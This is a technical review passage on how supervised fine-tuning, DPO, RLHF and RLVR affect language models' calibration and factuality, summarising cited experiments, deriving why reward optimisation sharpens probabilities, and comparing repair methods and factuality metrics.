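Xiao and colleagues credit OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with the first observation that a well-calibrated pretrained model became poorly calibrated after RLHF. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites that report and a 2022 study by Kadavath and others as evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident, possibly by sharpening their output probabilities. But comparing a pretrained model with a finished one measures the effect of SFT as well as RLHF.

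Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured the effects of SFT and RLHF separately on LLaMA-7B and attributed the increase in calibration error to SFT. They trained the model on example answers for three passes, then applied RLHF, and computed ECE for next-word prediction, for naming entities in Wikipedia text and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. SFT generally raised ECE, and more passes raised it further. Machine-written examples raised it more than the more varied examples written by volunteers. RLHF then caused no significant further increase, even after three passes.

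The RLHF result is weaker than it looks. To save computing power, the team ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their SFT experiments showed that LoRA limits damage to calibration. They also started RLHF from the model trained on machine-written examples, which was already the worst calibrated. Still, a recent example in *CATTO* (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. ECE was 18.1% after SFT and 19.5% after DPO, so most of the error was there before preference tuning began.

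SFT can also improve calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with only the correct letter as the target. The largest model's ECE fell from 16.8% to 6.0%, and its calibration also improved on a test it had not trained on. The result probably differs from Zhu's because of the targets. If 60% of questions of a certain kind have the answer B, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.6. Training a model to imitate long, fluent answers does not teach it its own chance of being right in this way.

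Huang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of base models with assistants. They asked five pairs of models 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and counted the wrong answers with a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The third column below, calculated from their counts, adjusts for the assistants also giving many more right answers at that confidence.

| Model | High-confidence errors, base → assistant | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
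|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

High-confidence errors rose 10- to 35-fold. Two annotators checked 500 of the assistants' confident errors and confirmed 98.6% of them, so grading mistakes don't explain the rise. The exact multiples are less reliable. Another table in the same paper shows the errors of Qwen3-8B rising 10-fold instead of 35-fold, and the tables are inconsistent on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. But the paper consistently shows confident errors rising.

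To separate the effects of the training stages, Huang and colleagues ran the same questions through the public checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so length can't explain the differences between stages.

| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% (63 answers) | 4% |
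| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

SFT multiplied the number of confident errors by 4, DPO by 2.4 and RLVR by 1.4. DPO added the most confident errors (363), followed by RLVR (231) and SFT (195). Because every stage contributed, a study that looks at only one can easily mistake it for the sole cause.

In a second series, from Mistral 7B to the chat model Zephyr, answer length distorted the count of high-confidence errors. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, the count fell from 186 to 13 after SFT and then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT count was low because the model answered in full sentences, and ordinary variation in words like "the" and "official" pulled its average probability below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model had more confident errors than the base model (1,473 compared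 with 1,341).

Xiao and colleagues report confidence errors of 14% to 20% on multiple-choice questions for four models after DPO or RLHF. They chose these models for their poor calibration, and found that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated. Their results therefore show how bad the problem can get, but not how common it is.

### How much is due to the template and to repetition

Some of the gap between base models and assistants comes from the chat template. When Huang and colleagues gave three assistants the questions in a bare question-and-answer format instead, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B. The base models had made 63, 92 and 18 such errors, respectively.

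Removing the template eliminated about half of Mistral's excess errors, two thirds of Qwen's and 85% of Llama's. The paper attributes most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' weights, but these counts don't support that for every model. The weights do matter, since the remaining count was still 4 to 14 times the base model's. The comparison is a little uneven because the base models' prompt contained two worked examples that the bare format lacked.

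The effect of DPO alone is clearest in an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained the finished Mistral 7B assistant further with DPO for up to ten passes over 3,000 preference pairs.

| Passes of DPO | High-confidence errors | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 0.282 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 46.8% | 0.324 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 0.391 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 0.410 |

The starting model already made 1,615 such errors, so the first pass added only 15, while eight passes added almost 800. The ECE figures are less certain. Another table lists ECE after one pass as 0.377, and if that is right, most of the rise to 0.391 disappears. The data also mattered, since one pass on a different preference set, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, added 103 errors.

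Qwen3-8B was an exception. Its probabilities were more spread out at the start, and DPO did not steadily widen the gap between its two most likely words. Light preference tuning of a model that is already an assistant may therefore do little harm to calibration. The Tülu 3 checkpoints show a larger effect, but their DPO was a full training stage that began from an SFT model.

### How optimising a reward sharpens probabilities

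For two answers A and B to the same request, the exact solution to the RLHF objective, given in the first section, implies that

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose the SFT model gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, A's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Preference tuning multiplies the odds of A by $e^{2}$, or 7.4, raising them from 1.5 to 11.1. The probability of A rises to 0.92, whether or not A is true.

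Sharpening causes overconfidence only to the extent that the reward tracks something other than truth. For example, the SFT model is well calibrated if it gives A 60% confidence on many such questions and A is right on 60% of them. If the reward model always favours A, perhaps for its style, the tuned model gives A with 92% confidence and is still right 60% of the time. If the reward model always favours the true answer, the tuned model's top answer is always right, but its confidence is 92% when that answer is A and 83% when it isn't, so the model is slightly underconfident.

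The same formula explains how a model can stop reflecting disagreement among judges. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that judges prefer A 73% of the time. If the model was equally likely to give A or B before tuning, the optimal tuned model also gives A 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, but 88% when $\beta$ is 0.5 and more than 99.99% when $\beta$ is 0.1. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They suggest that this training also teaches a model to put nearly all its probability on one letter in multiple-choice questions, though they infer this from the models' overconfidence and do not test it separately.

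If this account is right, a smaller $\beta$ should do more harm, and it did in Huang and colleagues' experiments. After one pass of DPO on Mistral, the model made 1,595 confident errors with $\beta$ at 0.2, 1,630 at 0.1 and 1,701 at 0.05. The small effect is unsurprising after one pass, because the formula describes the result of training to completion, and real training stops well short of that.

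### Why DPO has no natural stopping point

Let $u$ be $\beta$ times the log of $\rho_\theta(y_w)/\rho_\theta(y_l)$, the quantity inside the DPO loss. If a pair always gets the same label, the loss is $-\log\sigma(u)$, which keeps falling as $u$ grows, so no finite gap between the two answers minimizes it. Huang and colleagues base a theorem on this, concluding that for questions about facts the model has not learned, DPO pushes the gap towards infinity and the probability of the answer's first word towards 1.

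The first half of that conclusion depends on one-sided labels. If a share $q$ of judges prefer A and the rest prefer B, the expected loss is

$$-\,q\log\sigma(u)\;-\;(1-q)\log\sigma(-u)$$

This loss is lowest where $\sigma(u)=q$, or $u=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If 73% of the labels favour A, the best $u$ is about 1, and a larger $u$ raises the loss. A finite optimum can still be extreme. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $u=1$ means training has multiplied the odds of A over B by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

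When a data set contains each pair only once, with one label, the loss is computed as if all judges agreed, even if a second judge would have disagreed. Similar pairs with opposite labels may restrain the model at first, but after many passes over the data it can fit each label individually. This would explain why the first pass on Mistral did so little harm and later passes did much more.

The second half of the conclusion depends on an assumption that the loss doesn't guarantee. DPO can widen the gap by making the losing answer less probable, without making the winning one more probable. If both answers start at a probability of 0.01, and training lowers the winning one to 0.005 and the losing one to 0.00005, the ratio between them grows to 100 even though both have become less likely. The theorem therefore shows that DPO pushes the probabilities in the training pairs apart, but only experiments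 can show whether this causes confident errors on new questions. It did in Mistral but not in Qwen3-8B.

### Reward models that prefer high stated confidence

Preference tuning can distort verbalised confidence more directly, because the stated confidence is part of the text that the reward model scores. Leng and colleagues took answers from RewardBench, added a prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and appended a random score to each answer. In one test they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad, although low confidence would have been more appropriate for the bad answers.

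A training experiment supports the link to overconfidence. The team tuned Llama 3 8B with PPO twice, using the same ordinary reward model. In the second run, they added the confidence prompt to a quarter of the single-turn requests, so that the reward model could influence the model's stated confidence. When the models answered CommonsenseQA questions directly, ECE was higher after the second run (0.222) than after the first (0.173). AUROC was lower, at 0.51 compared with 0.58, so stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones after the second run.

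Without that prompt, the harm is less clear. In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, ECE was lower after ordinary PPO than before it in nine of twelve comparisons. They write that PPO made calibration worse, and their charts do show stated confidence bunching near the top of the scale after preference tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 when the model reasoned step by step, because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. For a model that is overconfident at every level, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, and that sum barely changed, from 0.985 to 0.996.

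### RLVR and confidence

Rewarding correct answers gives the model no incentive to preserve its uncertainty. Suppose that one candidate answer is right with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and the model gives the first with probability $c$. The expected reward is $0.6c + 0.4(1-c)$, or $0.4+0.2c$, which is highest at $c=1$. A model that maximizes this reward always gives the likelier answer, so its probabilities no longer reflect the 40% chance of error. Any confidence that the model states in words has no effect on the reward.

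In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed this in Qwen3-8B during training with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. The model's average confidence on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. To separate overconfidence from the gain in accuracy, the team also computed a positive calibration error, which covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their published formula can't produce a value higher than ECE, so they probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone. If so, those answers became more overconfident even though overall ECE improved.

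Ma and colleagues argue that the optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct chain of reasoning. They prove only that such a model is one of the optimal ones, since a model that spreads its probability over several correct chains gets exactly the same reward.

Yaldiz and colleagues found a similar pattern on CommonsenseQA. GRPO raised their largest model's accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8% and lowered its ECE from 16.8% to 14.8%, but nearly all its confidences stayed close to 1. This is partly because they measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter, which the model writes after reasoning. Once the reasoning has settled on B, the letter B is almost certain to follow. Its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning pointed to an answer, but says little about whether the reasoning was sound. Evaluators should be wary of this measure in any model that reasons before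 it answers.

### Repairs after training

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It divides the model's raw scores for the options by a number $T$, chosen on held-out questions to minimise calibration error. A $T$ above 1 spreads the probabilities out without changing their order, so the most probable answer stays the same. Xiao and colleagues found that it reduced calibration error from 14–20% to 6–11%. Temperature scaling can't affect the win rate if the developer adjusts only the reported confidence and generates answers as before.

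A single temperature cannot undo every change that a reward makes to a model's probabilities. In the earlier example, the SFT model gave A a probability of 0.6, and a reward in favour of A raised it to 0.92. A temperature of 5.9 would bring it back to 0.6. But if the reward had favoured B by the same amount, B would have gone from 0.4 to 0.83, and the same temperature would bring it down only to 0.57, leaving B more likely than A, the reverse of the SFT model's ranking.

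Calibration-aware fine-tuning goes further by training the model again. Xiao and colleagues trained the tuned models to give the correct letter on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, much as Yaldiz and colleagues did later. ECE fell to between 2% and 7%, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. AlpacaEval win rates hardly changed, going from 21.4 to 22.6 for Tülu 3 8B, from 24.2 to 22.9 for Olmo 2, and from 26.0 to 26.8 for Mistral, while Vicuna stayed at 2.6.

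Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling shrinks on unfamiliar questions. On ARC-Challenge, a science test that neither method had used, Tülu 3 8B had almost the same ECE with either method, about 0.07. Fine-tuning was clearly better for Olmo 2 and Mistral, and temperature scaling was slightly better for Vicuna. All these tests used answer letters, so they don't establish that either method works for written answers.

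Changing only the prompt or the decoding method does much less. Huang and colleagues tested several such changes against confident errors, requiring the model to keep at least 97% of its confident right answers. Under that condition, none removed more than about 8% of the errors. An instruction to admit uncertainty removed 75% of them in Qwen3-8B, but it also removed a third of the model's right answers. Asking the Tülu 3 DPO model to review its answers made it withdraw nearly all of them, including the right ones. Repeated sampling didn't help much because, at a temperature of 0.7, Mistral gave the same wrong answer again about 68% of the time.

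### Repairs during training

Other remedies change the training objective. The table lists them with the two described above. The sizes of the gains are not comparable across rows because the results come from different models, questions and confidence signals.

| Remedy | What it changes | Calibration error | Accuracy or win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Probabilities after training | 0.14–0.20 → 0.06–0.11 | Same answers |
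| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Further training on answer letters | 0.14–0.20 → 0.02–0.07 | Accuracy up 1–4 points, win rates similar |
| PPO-C | Reward during PPO | 0.17 → 0.05 on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy up 0.6 points, Arena-Hard 14.6 → 13.7 |
| Bounded-margin DPO | Cap on the DPO gap | 0.39 → 0.33 after eight passes | Accuracy 43.8% → 47.6% |
| CATTO | Extra term in the DPO loss | 2.2–7.6 points lower than DPO | Accuracy down at most 1.3 points |
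| RLCR | Confidence penalty in the RLVR reward | 0.37 → 0.14 | Accuracy 57.4% → 56.5% |
| DCPO | Separate rewards for answer and confidence | 0.37 → 0.13 | Accuracy 57.4% → 60.8% |

**PPO-M and PPO-C.** Both methods from Leng and colleagues address the reward model's taste for high confidence, and neither needs an answer key. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on the better answer in each pair and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer. It then adjusts the score:

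$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer alone, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 receives a reward of 1.9 with a confidence of 0.9, and 1.2 with a confidence of 0.2. An answer that scores 0.5 receives 0.1 with a confidence of 0.9, and 0.8 with a confidence of 0.2. High confidence therefore raises the reward for above-average answers and lowers it for below-average ones.

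But "good" here means scored highly by the reward model, which may be wrong about the facts. The adjustment is also linear in $s$, so whenever the expected score is above average, even slightly, the model maximizes its reward by stating full confidence. The results reflect this limitation. On SciQ, a set of science questions, PPO-M cut the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.068 to 0.027 and PPO-C cut it to 0.032, so average confidence came closer to accuracy. But AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 with PPO-M and 0.59 with PPO-C, so confidence became less useful for identifying errors.

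**Bounded-margin DPO.** Huang and colleagues cap $u$ in the DPO loss, so training stops widening the gap between the two responses in a pair once it is large enough. In their main version, the cap is 3.8 (a preference probability of 98%) when the reference model is certain of its first word, and falls towards 1.4 (80%) as its uncertainty grows. In effect, the method treats every label as somewhat noisy, which gives the loss a finite optimum.

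After eight training passes on Mistral, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 for ordinary DPO, and kept its accuracy. The cap mainly protects against excessive training. Ordinary DPO made only 1,630 confident errors after one pass, so a developer who stopped there would have lost little by not using the cap. The cap also doesn't remove the overconfidence the model had at the start, and the capped model's ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363 over ten passes. The team ran reasoning tests but did not measure win rates.

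**CATTO**, a method from Parikh and colleagues, adds a term to the DPO loss that compares the model's confidence in each token with an estimate of whether the token is correct. A token counts as correct if it matches the training answer, which need not be factually true. If a token is correct with probability 0.7 and the model's confidence is $c$, the expected penalty is $0.7(1-c)+0.3c$. This is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a confidence of 1, so the calibrated confidence does not minimize the penalty. CATTO still reduced ECE in the team's experiments, but in the example mentioned earlier ECE only fell from 19.5% to 17.6%.

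RLCR, a method for RLVR, has the model state a confidence and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward, so the model earns the most reward by stating its actual confidence. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, RLCR reduced ECE for stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.75.

DCPO, their own method, rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness and applies a calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The confidence target combines whether this answer was right with the fraction of the model's eight attempts at the problem that were right. If five of the eight succeed, that fraction is 0.625, which is more informative about the model's chance of success than a single result. Yaldiz and colleagues instead adjust the probability of the answer letter during reinforcement learning, and report that ECE fell by up to 9 points without loss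 of accuracy.

### Whether calibration has to cost accuracy or preference

Ma and colleagues offer a proof that improving accuracy and improving calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. The parameter change that most improves accuracy then partly opposes the one that most improves calibration. They assume that confidence and correctness are positively related across a model's responses, so making correct responses more probable tends to raise average confidence, which is already too high.

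However, this conflict concerns only the direction of the next training step. It doesn't imply that the best reachable model must sacrifice one goal for the other. Under the RLCR reward, for example, a model that is right with probability $p$ and states $p$ as its confidence gains $p$ on average for correctness and loses $p(1-p)$ to the Brier penalty, so its expected reward is $p^2$. That is 0.36 at 60% accuracy and 0.64 at 80%. The expected reward always rises with accuracy, and at any given accuracy it is highest when the model's stated confidence matches that accuracy.

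In mathematics, RLCR's average accuracy was about one point below GRPO's when both had to state a confidence (56.5% against 57.4%). RLCR was ahead on three of the five tests and behind on the two AIME sets, which are small. On code, it trailed GRPO on all three tests, by 1 to 5 points. Ordinary GRPO, which doesn't state a confidence, averaged 60.4% in mathematics, and DCPO matched it with 60.8%. Without the separation between its rewards, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE doubled, which suggests that the usual loss of accuracy comes from mixing the two rewards.

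Xiao and colleagues describe a different limit, a critical accuracy above which a model cannot be perfectly calibrated. They report that a more intensive version of their fine-tuning took Tülu 3 8B past it, with an accuracy of 83% and an ECE of 0.09. In their experiment, this way of gaining accuracy came with some overconfidence. But the threshold can't be a general barrier for ordinary ECE, because a model can have zero ECE at any accuracy by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as the previous section explained.

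There is also evidence that tuning leaves much of the information about a model's errors in its internal state. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones using Mistral's internal state near its last layer. The classifier's AUROC was 0.81 without the extra DPO and 0.80 after ten passes, even though the model's output had become less informative about its errors.

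It is less clear whether better calibration must lower win rate. The fine-tuned models of Xiao and colleagues and the PPO variants of Leng and colleagues roughly kept their scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but models don't have to state their confidence in those tests, so the judges never saw the probabilities or scores whose calibration had improved. People tend to rate assertive answers highly, so an answer that states only 60% confidence may well lose votes to one that sounds certain. An evaluator could test this by having judges compare the same answers with and without an accurate statement of confidence, then repeating the comparison with judges who know which answers are wrong.

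## Measuring factuality and finding losses after preference tuning

A model can be well calibrated and still make many false claims, so factuality has to be tested separately. Preference tuning can affect factuality by changing which facts the model recalls, how readily it guesses, or how many claims it makes in an answer, and a single accuracy figure can't separate these effects.

### Short answers

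In the simplest tests, each question has one short, indisputable answer and the model has no search tool. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, has 4,326 such questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) reports that some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong and that its questions come from too narrow a range of documents. The cleaned version it introduces has 1,000 questions and is currently used, for example in the model report *Thomson* (2026). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test, FACTS Parametric, with questions on subjects that interest many users. Its developers required Wikipedia to support every answer, so that models had probably seen the answer in training, and they avoided yes-or-no questions because a model can guess those.

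An evaluator should sort each checkpoint's answers into correct, wrong and abstained, and report all three counts. For the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), team members wrote more than 100 questions about obscure facts, such as how many goals the footballer Sun Jihai scored in the Premier League. Claude Sonnet 4 got 68.6% right and 16.7% wrong, and declined the other 14.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 67.9% right and 32.1% wrong, and never declined. Their accuracy was almost the same, but DeepSeek-V3.1 gave nearly twice as many wrong answers.

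Accuracy on attempted questions does separate them, at 80% for Claude and 68% for DeepSeek. However, a model could score 100% on that measure by answering one easy question and declining the rest. SimpleQA's F1 score therefore takes the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. With $N$ questions, $C$ correct answers and $W$ wrong ones, it simplifies to:

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N + C + W}$$

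Claude has an F1 of 0.74 and DeepSeek 0.68. Each additional attempt adds 1 to the denominator of F1, and a correct one also adds 2 to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For Claude that threshold is 37%, so F1 still rewards some answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

Measured factuality also depends on how the grader defines an error. The SimpleQA grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) counts an answer as wrong if it is incomplete or adds a false claim, and as "not attempted" if it is too vague to make a factual claim. If the question is how long the Hundred Years' War lasted, "116 years" would be correct, "116 years, from 1337 to 1454" would be wrong because the war ended in 1453, and "a long time" would probably be "not attempted". A model that adds more detail after preference tuning can therefore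 make more errors on this test even if it recalls the requested fact as well as before. Asking both checkpoints for the answer alone would show whether the added detail caused the extra errors.

### A penalty for wrong answers

F1 has no setting for how costly an error is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a score that does. The evaluator chooses a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model is right with probability $p$, the expected score for answering is:

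$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6, so the model scores better by declining the second question.

Applying this to the FlagEval results gives the following scores per 100 questions.

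| Threshold | Penalty per error | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68.6 | 67.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 51.9 | 35.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 18.5 | −28.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −81.7 | −221.0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, a model that declined every question would score 0 and beat both. At a threshold of 0, the score is ordinary accuracy, and abstaining never beats guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining and one, WildBench, gives partial credit. A developer who uses such benchmarks to choose between checkpoints will tend to favour the one that guesses more.

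The table is somewhat unfair to both models because neither was told that errors would lose points. Some evaluators deliberately hide the penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that look up documents before answering, and applies an undisclosed penalty of 4 points per error to measure how they behave as shipped. Kalai and colleagues instead recommend stating the threshold in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it.

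A later experiment shows how much this changes the incentives. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave SimpleQA to four frontier models. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5 got 49% right and about 44% wrong. The team then had it answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Errors fell to about 14% and accuracy fell to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, a version of the same method improved GPT-5's score both with no penalty for wrong answers and with a penalty of 1. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the same pattern. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, a sign of overconfidence.

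Both checkpoints are worth testing with and without a stated penalty. The test without a penalty measures how readily each checkpoint guesses in ordinary use, where people rarely specify a threshold. The test with a penalty measures whether each can hold back from guessing when told to. Preference tuning could worsen behavior in one test without affecting the other.

Some of the questions should have no available answer, because a model can abstain often and still abstain on the wrong questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests whether models that receive retrieved documents abstain on the right questions, and scores correct abstentions separately from attempts at answerable questions. Correct abstention did not increase significantly with model size among 20 open-weight models, or with release date among all 27 models tested. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a more accurate checkpoint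 also abstains correctly more often.

### Long answers

To grade a long answer, evaluators usually have a language model split it into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one fact. "Edward III, who became king in 1327, claimed the French throne" contains two. A program then looks for evidence on each claim, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. FActScore, for example, checks the claims in biographies against Wikipedia and reports the share that are supported.

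A claim can be true even if the source doesn't mention it, especially when the subject is obscure. If tuning leads a model to write about more obscure details, its measured error rate may rise partly because the source omits them, so evaluators should check a sample of unsupported claims from both checkpoints by hand. They should also use the same program to split both checkpoints' answers into claims, because splitting a sentence more finely changes the counts.

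Precision is the share of claims that are true. Recall is the share of what the answer should contain that it does contain, so it needs a reference list or a target number of claims, $K$. With $S$ true claims out of $n$, the target version is:

$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R = \min\Big(\frac{S}{K},\,1\Big), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a model's answer contains 20 claims before preference tuning and 40 afterwards.

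| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 17 of 20 | 32 of 40 |
| False claims | 3 | 8 |
| Precision | 85% | 80% |
| Recall, target of 32 | 53% | 100% |
| F1, target of 32 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| F1, target of 17 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Precision fell by 5 points, while true claims nearly doubled and false ones more than doubled. F1 is much higher for the longer answer with a target of 32 claims, but higher for the shorter one with any target of 18 or fewer. The evaluator therefore has to set the target before seeing the results, based on how much detail users want.

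The drop in precision doesn't prove that the model lost factual knowledge. If the first 20 claims are as accurate as before, the 20 additional ones are 75% accurate, perhaps because the model's most reliable facts came first. To test this, evaluators can compare precision over the first 20 claims of each answer or prompt both checkpoints for exactly 20 facts.

Precision suits a reader who will rely on individual claims without checking them. The number of false claims per answer matters more where one mistake can do serious harm, as in advice on drug doses. F1 suits overviews in which omissions are also a fault. Precision at equal length most directly measures whether tuning damaged factuality, but evaluations should also report ordinary precision and the average number of claims, because users will see the full answers.

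Several long-form tests are in use in 2026. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, used four of them.

| Test | What it adds |
|---|---|
| FactBench | Prompts from real use |
| LongFact | Requests for long factual answers |
| Biography | Life stories of named people |
| FactRBench | Reference claims for measuring recall |
| FACTS Grounding | Answers based on a supplied document |

Liu and Wang measured precision with VeriScore, which checks claims against retrieved evidence. *Thomson* reports results on FACTS Grounding, the last test in the table. It has 860 prompts with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and three LLM judges decide whether each answer stays within its document. An answer that repeats an error in the document can pass, so this test can't replace the others.

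### What further DPO did to seven models

The most direct evidence of a loss comes from *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026). The team trained seven released assistants on preference pairs derived from the Skywork dataset, once with standard DPO and once with F-DPO, their own variant. These models were already instruction-tuned, so the results show the effect of another round of preference tuning. The table gives the share of answers to held-out prompts that the team counted as hallucinated.

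| Model | Start | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Standard DPO raised the rate in five models and lowered it in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 1B. Every rate is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests a test set of about 500 prompts. If so, the increases for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-14B are 10 and 4 answers, and either could easily be due to chance. Only the increases for Qwen2-7B and Gemma 2 2B, of 28 and 22 answers, are larger than chance would usually produce.

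On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, standard DPO raised the error rate in six of the seven models, but not the same models as on the first set. Llama 3.2 1B, which had improved on the first set, went from 0.110 to 0.150. Gemma 2 9B, which had got worse, went from 0.023 to 0.013. Overall, the results suggest that this kind of training tends to increase errors, but they don't reliably show which models it affects.

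The definition of a hallucination here is also loose. Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10 without reference material, and counted scores below 5 as hallucinations. They instructed the judge not to be harsh. Judges can easily overlook errors, as an earlier section described, but the team compared this judge's scores with human ones on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8.

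The judge sometimes lowered factuality scores for reasons other than factual errors. One test prompt was a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The standard DPO model complied and got a factuality score of 1, on the grounds that its answer promoted illegal and unethical actions. The F-DPO model refused and got a 9. With prompts like this one, a difference in how readily models refuse can be measured as a difference in hallucination.

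### Why preference tuning sometimes improves factuality

Other results show preference tuning improving factuality. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF and DPO among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. DPO also raised Olmo 3's recall of short facts. It raised Tülu 3's score on TruthfulQA but lowered that model's recall. These studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the training data, the judge and the length of the answers can each explain part of the disagreement.

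The data matter because DPO trains a model on whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, only the preferred answer is true in 200, only the rejected answer is true in 100, and the two are equally accurate in the other 700. The labels then favour truth by 100 pairs. If the two counts were swapped, the labels would favour falsehood. Olmo 3's preferred answers came from a much larger model than its rejected ones, so they were probably true more often. A developer can estimate this balance before training by fact-checking a few hundred pairs.

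An experiment by Chaduvula and colleagues supports this explanation. For five of their models, they reversed every preference pair that ranked a false answer above a true one, then ran standard DPO. All five models had lower hallucination rates than after DPO on the original labels. The rate was 0.176 instead of 0.238 for Qwen2-7B, and 0.064 instead of 0.092 for Gemma 2 9B. Both rates were slightly lower than before DPO, so the misordered labels seem to account for most of the increase in hallucination in those two models.

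The same tuned model could improve on TruthfulQA and get worse under a judge without references. Tests with answer keys mostly measure recall or resistance to familiar misconceptions, while scores from a judge without references also depend on tone, refusals and completeness.

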